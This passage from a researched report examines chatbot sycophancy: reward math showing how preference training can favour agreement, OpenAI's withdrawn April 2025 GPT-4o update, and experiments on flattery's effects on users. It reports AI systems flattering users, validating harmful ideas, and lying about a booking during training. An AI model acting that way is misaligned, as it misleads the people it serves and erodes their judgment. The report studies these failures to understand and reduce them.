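E is the average over the replies the chatbot would have written before training. In words, agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies are over-represented among the chatbot's high-scoring replies.

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of the two averages. For example, if a chatbot starts out agreeing 30% of the time, and agreeing replies always score half a point more than corrections, training would raise agreement to 41% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 4.

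Only average scores matter when training is gentle, but a few very high scores can outweigh the average when it is strong. Suppose that corrections always score 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 3. Agreeing replies then average only 0.3. From the same 30% start, gentle training (β = 0.5) reduces agreement to 26%, but strong training (β = 2) raises it to 71%. A company could therefore see sycophancy fall in a cautious first run, then rise when it trains harder on the same reward.

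Best-of-N follows a similar rule but uses a reply's rank among the chatbot's possible replies instead of exp(βr). The earlier example, in which choosing from four replies raised flattery from 25% to 68%, is the extreme case where every flattering reply outranks every non-flattering one.

Shapira and colleagues trace the scores back to the raters. If the reward model fits their choices perfectly, agreeing replies have the higher average score exactly when

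E[ln(p ÷ (1 − p))] > 0,

where p is the chance that raters prefer a given agreeing reply to a given correction. A few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. If raters favour the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, the average is negative and the reward favours correction. Raters who firmly reject the worst flattery can therefore offset a mild liking for agreement.

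To find out how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-N selection made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

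So preference training can make a chatbot more or less truthful, and on most of these questions the true answer earned the higher reward. That is somewhat reassuring for factual questions. Personal advice is probably harder, because a rater often can't know which reply is right.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that training produces more sycophancy when users rate the replies to their own messages, because they are likely to believe any mistakes those messages contain. The researchers haven't tested this. If they are right, a company that trains on its users' reactions runs a greater risk of making its chatbot sycophantic than one that pays independent raters.

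### Agreement without a retention target

Newer evidence suggests that raters like agreement less than the 2023 study implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three sets of human choices. In most comparisons where people clearly had a more agreeable answer to choose, they preferred it only modestly, picking it about 59% of the time in two of the datasets and 52% in the third. Under the usual formula for preference scores, those rates correspond to leads of about 0.36 and 0.1 points, respectively, if the answers don't differ in any other way.

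Raters often had good reason to prefer agreement, because the user was right. The datasets differed when users made unsound claims about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own questions, the preferred answer to such claims was more agreeable than the rejected one far more often than it was less agreeable, a gap of 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries, the gap was −2.3 points. This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' suspicion, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

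Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, found two other sources of sycophancy that can arise without a retention target. Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge answers. When the researchers told such a judge to value qualities such as empathy or social harmony, a small chatbot trained on its scores agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when they told the judge to play those qualities down. They had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. Values picked at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

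Personalisation had the larger effect. Across 14 models, putting a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, without further training. A company that adds a memory feature because customers find it useful may also make its chatbot more sycophantic.

Training a chatbot to be warm can have the same result. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers rewritten to sound more caring. The rewrites were meant to add empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend without changing any facts. The models still became less accurate and more sycophantic, perhaps because they had learned from human writing that people who are being kind tend not to contradict each other.

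If training a chatbot to sound warmer also makes it more sycophantic, a company could increase sycophancy without ever rewarding a false statement. Heart reactions on Meta AI favoured a warmer tone, which may also make the chatbot somewhat less candid.

### Correcting the reward

A developer who knows that a reward favours agreement can subtract a penalty from it. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest one that stops training from making the problem worse. When the user's belief is false, the corrected score is r − λA, with

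λ = (1 ÷ β) × ln(E[exp(βr) | A = 1] ÷ E[exp(βr) | A = 0]),

or zero if that is negative. In the example where agreeing replies always score half a point more, λ is 0.5, which cancels their lead exactly. The chatbot then goes on agreeing 30% of the time, as it did before training. The penalty prevents an increase, but removing the original 30% would take a larger one.

They did not train a model with this correction, but they point to a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward in best-of-N selection. The method depends on recognising both agreement and false beliefs. This is feasible for a wrong date or an arithmetic mistake, but much harder when a woman asks whether she was right to miss her sister's wedding. Under strong training, a chatbot may also learn subtle forms of agreement that the measure does not detect.

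Williams and colleagues tried two other remedies. They added ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful encouragement but improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would think the problem had shrunk. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it mostly replaced lies about the booking with attempts to talk the user out of the trip.

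Meta's character team found that a chatbot's habit can persist even when training doesn't reward it. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Flattery may not spread in the same way, but the result is a reason to check the chatbot's answers as well as the reward.

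The team also learned to train less aggressively. The reward model scored its twelfth version higher than the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but active users engaged with it 2.9% less. The team now aims to keep that win rate below 65%. The limit helps keep a faulty reward model from reducing engagement, which protects users only if engagement is good for them.

A simpler remedy is to give users' reactions less weight. In Han and colleagues' test, the version with the smaller heart reward lost less helpfulness than the one with the larger reward, but gained only about a third as many extra hearts. Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. But Meta's researchers favoured the smaller reward, so developers will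 sometimes give up part of such a gain, at least when they also measure the loss in helpfulness.

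## The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because it had made the chatbot too flattering. Chai openly trained its chatbot to keep people talking, whereas OpenAI denies optimising for time spent. OpenAI's motives are therefore harder to judge than Chai's, but its update affected far more people, since about 500 million used ChatGPT each week.

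Within days, OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. Journalists later interviewed its employees, some anonymously. Plaintiffs have since made allegations in court that are still unproven.

### An extra reward for thumbs-ups

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback when it adjusted ChatGPT's personality. The programmer Simon Willison called this explanation "relatively thin" (Willison, 2025). OpenAI gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

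OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several weighted rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest shift in weights can do this. In the invented scores below, the main reward is slightly higher for a candid answer, and the thumbs reward is higher for a flattering one.

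| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total if thumbs count for 10% | Total if thumbs count for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Flattering | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the thumbs reward has more than a quarter of the total weight. Two changes that each moved 15% of the weight towards what users like would look harmless alone, but together they would put the flattering answer ahead. This fits OpenAI's explanation, which OpenAI called an early assessment. Neither of its statements gave the actual weights.

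OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later results on personalisation by Bhattacharjee and colleagues make memory a more likely contributor than it seemed in 2025.

OpenAI was already training on users' choices before the April update. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues on how OpenAI developed GPT-4o. According to people who worked on the model, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

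Early versions that relied heavily on this method hardly improved on tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public voting site also known as Chatbot Arena. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. If the Journal's sources are right, the April update strengthened an influence that had shaped GPT-4o for about a year.

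### What the tests showed

The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on prepared questions before release. These covered maths, coding, chat and personality, but none of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so a chatbot could pass them and still be too eager to please ordinary users.

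OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI ran A/B tests on a handful of candidates. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

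The claim about daily return is crucial to the question of motive, and it comes from those four people. OpenAI says its A/B tests record usage patterns as well as ratings, but it gave no usage results for this update in either of its statements.

Before a launch, experienced staff also talk to the new model and judge how it feels, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI says that some of these testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but that none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Times's sources remember a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

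OpenAI released HH because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

One likely reason that people in the test liked a version the public soon mocked is that each of them saw only their own conversations. People enjoy praise for a business plan less once they find out that everybody else's plan got the same praise. In side-by-side votes, people also judge one answer at a time, and a compliment they like at first may annoy them after many repetitions. OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback is consistent with this, although neither statement includes data on how users' reactions changed over time.

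### The withdrawal

Complaints began right away. The Times reported that when somebody mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. It told other users that they were geniuses. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations praising hunger, which could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. OpenAI itself wrote that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

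Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery quickly by changing ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let personality problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the Times reports that GG was one of them. OpenAI went back to it anyway because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The withdrawal therefore removed the worst of the flattery, but the default model was still sycophantic.

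The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The April update, HH, was available for only about five days, so it can't explain crises that developed over weeks or months. Other versions of GPT-4o might have contributed, but a collection of cases can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

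### Targets for daily use

OpenAI was trying to increase use at the time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot. He said this was controversial inside the company, where some researchers did not see why use mattered. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, whether people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

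An internal OpenAI strategy paper for the first half of 2025 emerged in the US government's antitrust case against Google. The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* describes plans for two "moats", or protections against competitors, meant to boost daily usage. Redactions hide how OpenAI intended to build them. OpenAI wanted enough use in the first half of the year to test new sources of revenue in the second. The company also counted "even interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors in the broader sense.

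The paper is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted, because the company wrote it for internal use. But the passages The Decoder quotes don't connect the usage goal to how OpenAI trained its models.

In October 2025, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. He linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also had a target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which it missed, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). ChatGPT was still just short of a billion in late July 2026, The Information reported.

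According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight states went further in lawsuits filed on 14 October 2026, alleging that OpenAI used sycophancy to increase engagement. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to one argument rather than eight independent findings. In a *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General blames ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default, for drawing users "further and further into engagement".

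A private plaintiff makes a similar claim in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleging that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement". His lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had skewed towards overly supportive answers, but OpenAI was describing only the April update to the model.

Better evidence could come from OpenAI's own records. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that a coalition of 42 states demanded records in June 2026 on how the company keeps users engaged. California has also grouped private lawsuits over GPT-4o in a San Francisco court (Tech Justice Law, *Case Update*). The A/B test results for HH, the withdrawn update, and the messages in which managers decided to release it would be especially useful.

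### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In its August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It planned to have ChatGPT help people think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of giving them an answer.

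HH is a counterexample to OpenAI's argument that people return because ChatGPT is useful. If the Times's sources are right, people came back to HH more often, but OpenAI decided it was a worse product.

That month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users complained that the new model was cold. According to the Journal, one wrote on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off" someone they had come to see as a friend. Altman soon restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers.

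OpenAI then tried to make its newer models warmer without bringing back the flattery. It let users choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". In his October announcement, Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users.

In December, with Google catching up, Altman declared a "code red" and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". One result he wanted was first place on LM Arena, and he also asked for more personalisation. Less than eight months after the withdrawal, OpenAI was again planning to rely more on the kind of data it had blamed for the flattery. It told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from having too much influence, and that expert review and extensive testing let it make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable.

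GPT-4o's return was temporary. OpenAI told developers that their access to one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, would end on 16 February 2026, according to Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. It later announced the model's retirement. Tech Justice Law, which represents people suing OpenAI, suggested that the company wanted to avoid liability before going public. This is a guess, and companies also have ordinary reasons to retire old models.

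### Are newer models less sycophantic?

GPT-5 handled mental health crises better than GPT-4o. The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two in October 2025 and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting problems and gave more specific advice. But it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, though it still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

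OpenAI said that an October update led to 65% fewer answers that broke its mental health guidelines. This is a relative reduction, so it can't be used to tell how common such answers were before or after the update.

These results are encouraging, but a chatbot can respond well to someone in a crisis and still tell a healthy person that her bad plan is brilliant. The results also come from a 2025 model, and OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.5 by April 2026. One can't assume that each new version is as candid as the last, especially if the company uses more feedback to train it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of personalisation more recently, but they report an average across 14 models rather than a score for ChatGPT.

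A simple way to test a current model is to describe the same quarrel to it twice, once from each side. The woman who skipped her sister's wedding and the sister who seated her next to the cousin can't both be entirely right, so a chatbot that fully backs each of them is flattering at least one. Running the test with the "friendly" and "candid" personalities would also help show whether OpenAI has separated warmth from agreement.

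### Retention or a badly weighted rating?

The April update may have flattered users because OpenAI wanted them to keep returning, or because OpenAI weighted a rating badly without anyone trying to increase use.

User ratings explain the training better than return visits do. OpenAI and the Times both trace the problem to too much weight on answers users liked, and neither reports that anyone added return visits to the rewards. OpenAI also had a reasonable motive for using the ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer with no interest in retention might have made the same mistake.

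But OpenAI had a strategy to raise daily usage and, according to the Times, knew when it chose HH that people came back to that version more often. Although the rating can explain why HH flattered people, it can't explain why OpenAI released HH despite its own testers' doubts.

How often users came back may not have decided that choice either. Users also preferred HH's answers, so OpenAI might have chosen it even without looking at daily use. Telling the two influences apart would require knowing what OpenAI did with a candidate that users preferred but did not return to more often, or the reverse.

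If OpenAI had cared only about daily use, it would have had a reason to keep HH, so the quick withdrawal is some evidence that it cared about other things too. But public ridicule could have driven people away, so OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to withdraw it.

The Journal's report provides the most direct link between ratings and use. One person who worked on GPT-4o said training on user signals produced a "wow" bump in engagement, which OpenAI measured by daily active users. The report gives no figures and mentions no comparison group, and the training changed much more than how often the model flattered people. Still, staff who saw the bump had a commercial reason to keep the method, whatever their reason for adopting it.

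Most likely, users' ratings made the model flattering, and OpenAI's interest in retaining users made it more willing to release the model and to keep training on ratings afterwards. The evidence for the role of ratings is strong, since OpenAI itself accepts it, but the evidence about retention depends heavily on accounts from anonymous employees.

### Why some users wanted GPT-4o back

The people who protested in August 2025 wanted the milder GPT-4o they had been using since OpenAI withdrew the April update, not the update itself, which the company's most vocal users had hated. People seem to object to flattery when it is obvious, so a company that listens to complaints will remove the crudest flattery but may hear very little about the kind users don't notice.

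The protests also can't show that people missed the flattery. Someone who talked to GPT-4o every night may have missed its warmth, humour or familiarity. OpenAI may find it hard to restore the warmth without the flattery, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to sound warmer also made it more sycophantic.

It is also unclear how many people felt this way. OpenAI estimated after GPT-5's release that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people, enough to fill a forum with complaints but too few to have much effect on a goal of 5% more daily users. But people could prefer GPT-4o without showing such signs, and those willing to pay for it made up a larger share of OpenAI's revenue than of its users.

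A user can want a product back without depending on it. Some of these users may have been lonely and found real comfort in it, and others may have been neglecting friends who would have disagreed with them, but we can't tell which from their complaints alone.

Prepaid customers who lose a bonus can often get a similar one from another operator, but GPT-4o's admirers could not get the same companion from a rival chatbot. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers. Until then, subscribers had paid mainly for higher limits and more capable models. Some now paid to keep a particular personality, but they still lost it when OpenAI retired the model.

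## Experiments on flattery, return and dependence

The people who wanted GPT-4o back may have missed its flattery or something else about it, and their complaints don't show which. Experiments can better separate these explanations because researchers can randomly assign people to versions of a chatbot that differ in one respect. The experiments published since 2025 show fairly clearly that many people like a chatbot that takes their side. They provide much less evidence that flattery brings people back, or that people who come back become dependent.

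### How often chatbots endorse what users do

Cheng and colleagues published the final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in Science in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed something that a user had done or was thinking of doing. A separate model read the replies and decided whether each one explicitly endorsed the action, explicitly declined to endorse it, or took no clear position. The score was

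endorsement rate = endorsing replies ÷ (endorsing replies + non-endorsing replies).

They used three collections of messages:

- 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered, on Reddit or in advice columns. The human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the writer every time, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.
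- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models' endorsement rate was 47%.

In one exchange from the study, quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

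Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This figure is probably the average gap in percentage points across the three collections. It can't be an ordinary relative increase, because the human rate for the Reddit quarrels was zero. The gap for the requests for advice was 48 points, which would mean the models endorsed the user in about 87% of those cases, more than twice as often as people did.

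The rate excludes the many replies that took no clear position. For a typical model, only 885 of the requests for advice and 1,432 of the harmful statements produced a reply that counted. When the researchers counted the excluded replies in other ways, the models still endorsed users more than people did. For the quarrels, Cheng and colleagues told the models to give only a verdict, which ruled out the balanced answer a user might get in practice. They ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models that included GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the rates may not apply to current chatbots.

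### What flattery did to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum, in all of which the forum had judged the writer to be wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the forum. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

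In the third experiment, participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the participant's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as the opposite.

The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on 1-to-7 scales. Willingness to repair combines three questions, about apologising, acting to improve matters, and changing one's own behaviour.

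| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

These effects are large for a single reply or a short chat, though they were smallest when people discussed their own lives. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. In their letters, 75% of those who got the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the flattering one.

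Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed how far people's judgment moved. Flattering replies may have shifted people's judgment because they were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. A woman who has skipped her sister's wedding, for example, may end the conversation without having thought about her sister.

The experiments' main weakness is the lack of a neutral chatbot for comparison. They compared a chatbot that took the participant's side with one that took the other side, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often read replies meant to be neutral as mild approval.

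A later set of studies, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), included a neutral chatbot. The team included Lujain Ibrahim, who led the earlier research on training chatbots to sound warm, and Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, who worked on the Science paper. They had GPT-4o write the neutral replies with no instruction to take sides, then remove any remaining praise or validation. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. The researchers didn't ask the same questions as Cheng and colleagues, so this result doesn't refute the Science paper, but it suggests that some of the effect reported there came from the critical chatbot.

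It is also unclear who was right in the real quarrels. Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous kinds of conflict, such as excluding someone or getting involved in somebody else's business, and heard only one side, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined quarrels are better evidence that flattery misled people, because in those the forum had a clear view and the chatbot contradicted it.

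### Do people prefer flattery?

Participants in the Science experiments rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the flattering adviser more, by 6% to 8% for competence and 6% to 9% for morality. They described it as fair and objective about as often as the other group described the critical adviser that way, so they did not seem to notice the flattery.

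A preference for flattery over criticism is again unsurprising, but Ibrahim and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They had 500 people describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance.

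People who picked the flattering chatbot were more likely than others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Nearly half of the participants preferred one of the less flattering chatbots, so a company that offered only the flattering one would displease many of its users. But a company that chose a single default by majority vote would choose the flattering one.

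### A stated wish to return

A preference for flattery is commercially useful only if it changes what people do. In the Science experiments, participants rated how likely they would be to use the same adviser for similar questions, and their ratings were about 13% higher after flattery in the first and third experiments. The experiments did not track whether participants came back. Participants gave their ratings shortly after a chatbot had praised or criticised them, when the difference between praise and criticism was likely to matter most.

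Phone companies have better data on this. In the Australian trial of free airtime, researchers could see who was still topping up weeks after the credit was gone, whereas these chatbot experiments have no comparable data.

The three-week trial that Ibrahim and colleagues also ran comes closest. They asked participants to talk to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot 12 times, and 84% completed every session. Dropout did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. But participants got a $10 bonus for finishing, which may have kept them going whichever chatbot they had, so the result is a poor guide to what unpaid users do.

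Another trial did record what people chose to do afterwards. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to a companion chatbot or word games for three weeks, then tracked how much each group kept using them over the next four weeks. This is the right kind of measure, but the comparison can't separate the effect of flattery from the effects of the chatbot's other differences from word games. A trial with the same follow-up that compared a flattering chatbot with a candid one would be far more useful.

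Chai and Meta have observed users returning to their apps by choice, and OpenAI reportedly did the same for the update it withdrew, but none of them has published a test that isolates the effect of flattery. Academic researchers have varied flattery directly, but they relied on what people say they will do.

### Does the appeal last?

If people tire of a friendly chatbot, their first reactions will overstate how often they return. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The 2,028 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, had a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

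The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They found a pattern in the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, that corresponds to this behaviour, and added or subtracted different amounts of it to create five settings from −1 to +1. The chatbot was cold and formal at the low end, while at the high end it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had human experiences and showed interest in getting closer to the user. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a setting of about 0.3.

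This behaviour differs from flattery, since a chatbot can be affectionate and still tell someone she is wrong. But the two may go together in practice, because training a model to sound warm has also made it more sycophantic.

In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell slightly for the friendly versions and gradually rose for the cold ones. Participants liked moderately friendly versions best and rated the friendliest version lower. Throughout, they found the friendly and cold versions about equally helpful.

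These results are a problem for a company that chooses models based on one conversation or a three-hour test. If flattery wears off in the same way, it will bring people back less over time than early ratings suggest, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no such decline. People in their trial kept rating the flattering chatbot as more helpful for three weeks, and felt more understood by it as time went on.

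The two trials differed in length, model and what they varied, so the result of one might not predict the result of the other. Users may tire of a chatbot's jokes or invented childhood memories sooner than they tire of its agreement.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

Kirk and colleagues were mainly interested in a pattern known from addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they no longer enjoy as much. They measured wanting partly by asking participants how sad they felt when conversations ended. On a scale from 0 to 100, the relationship-seeking versions raised this sadness by about 6 points compared with the cold ones, and the gap grew over the four weeks. They also raised people's interest in having an AI companion in future by nearly 6 points, and people relied on them more, by just under 3 points.

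At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Because this measures behaviour, it is a useful check on the questionnaires, but the friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Goodbyes were most common at a moderate level of friendliness and also fairly common at the coldest setting. People may say goodbye to be polite, even when they don't expect to meet again.

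Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by how their ratings had changed. About 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a friendly version instead of a cold one. The increase was one person for every 11 who got a friendly version that discussed emotional topics instead of a cold one that discussed politics.

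The pattern was also common among people who talked to the cold versions, so a large part of the 23% can't be due to friendliness. On the study's figures, friendliness raised the share from roughly 21% to 25%. The pattern describes changes in ratings over a month, and nobody tested whether these people found it hard to stop.

In the trial, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot did not measurably change depression, anxiety, loneliness or social contact compared with the cold versions. The likely effect on emotional health was within 0.05 standard deviations of zero in either direction, which rules out all but a very small average effect over that period. People who discussed emotional subjects ended up in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the political discussions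 helped somewhat and the emotional ones had no effect, but this comparison was not randomized, so the evidence is weak.

People noticed when the chatbot could remember earlier conversations, but this memory did not make them like the chatbot more or improve their health.

### Three weeks of agreement

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues tests flattery more directly. It had 1,364 participants in the United States, including a group that used no chatbot. The chatbots were versions of the same model with the same instructions on tone and differed only in how they responded to people's opinions. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects may be smaller in everyday use.

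Participants rated each week how inclined they were to seek personal advice from the chatbot and from people close to them. People are usually more inclined to ask those close to them, but the gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among participants who had the flattering chatbot than among those who had the neutral one.

They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives, with an average score of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers think the flattering chatbot set a standard that friends found hard to match. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the flattering chatbot expected that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort. They also felt less need to discuss the problem further.

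But the flattering chatbot did not reduce the time participants spent with other people. It also had no significant effect on how well they felt other people understood them, their readiness to admit they might be wrong, or their general mood. The difference in satisfaction was less than a fifth of a point, and satisfaction was one of the trial's exploratory measures.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a small average effect may still matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. The effect may also grow over years or disappear once the novelty has gone, and a three-week trial can't show which. The results also don't establish dependence, because participants spent no less time with other people and the researchers did not report whether anyone found it hard to stop.

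### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI measured dependence more directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open).

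They used questionnaires to measure four outcomes:

- loneliness, from 1 to 4
- contact with family, friends and others, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence, from 1 to 5, which covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it
- problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, and that there were small differences between kinds of conversation. In a revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from either the chatbot's mode (voice or text) or the kind of conversation. News stories about the benefits of a friendly voice therefore describe results that the researchers no longer report.

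The versions did behave differently. By an automatic count using methods from a companion paper on ChatGPT use, 47% of text replies were empathetic, compared with 43% of replies from the engaging voice and 29% from the neutral one. People spent more time with the engaging voice than with text, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4. The change in design therefore increased use by about 40% with no detectable effect on dependence. But the extra time was less than two minutes a day, and an effect from so small an increase would be hard to detect.

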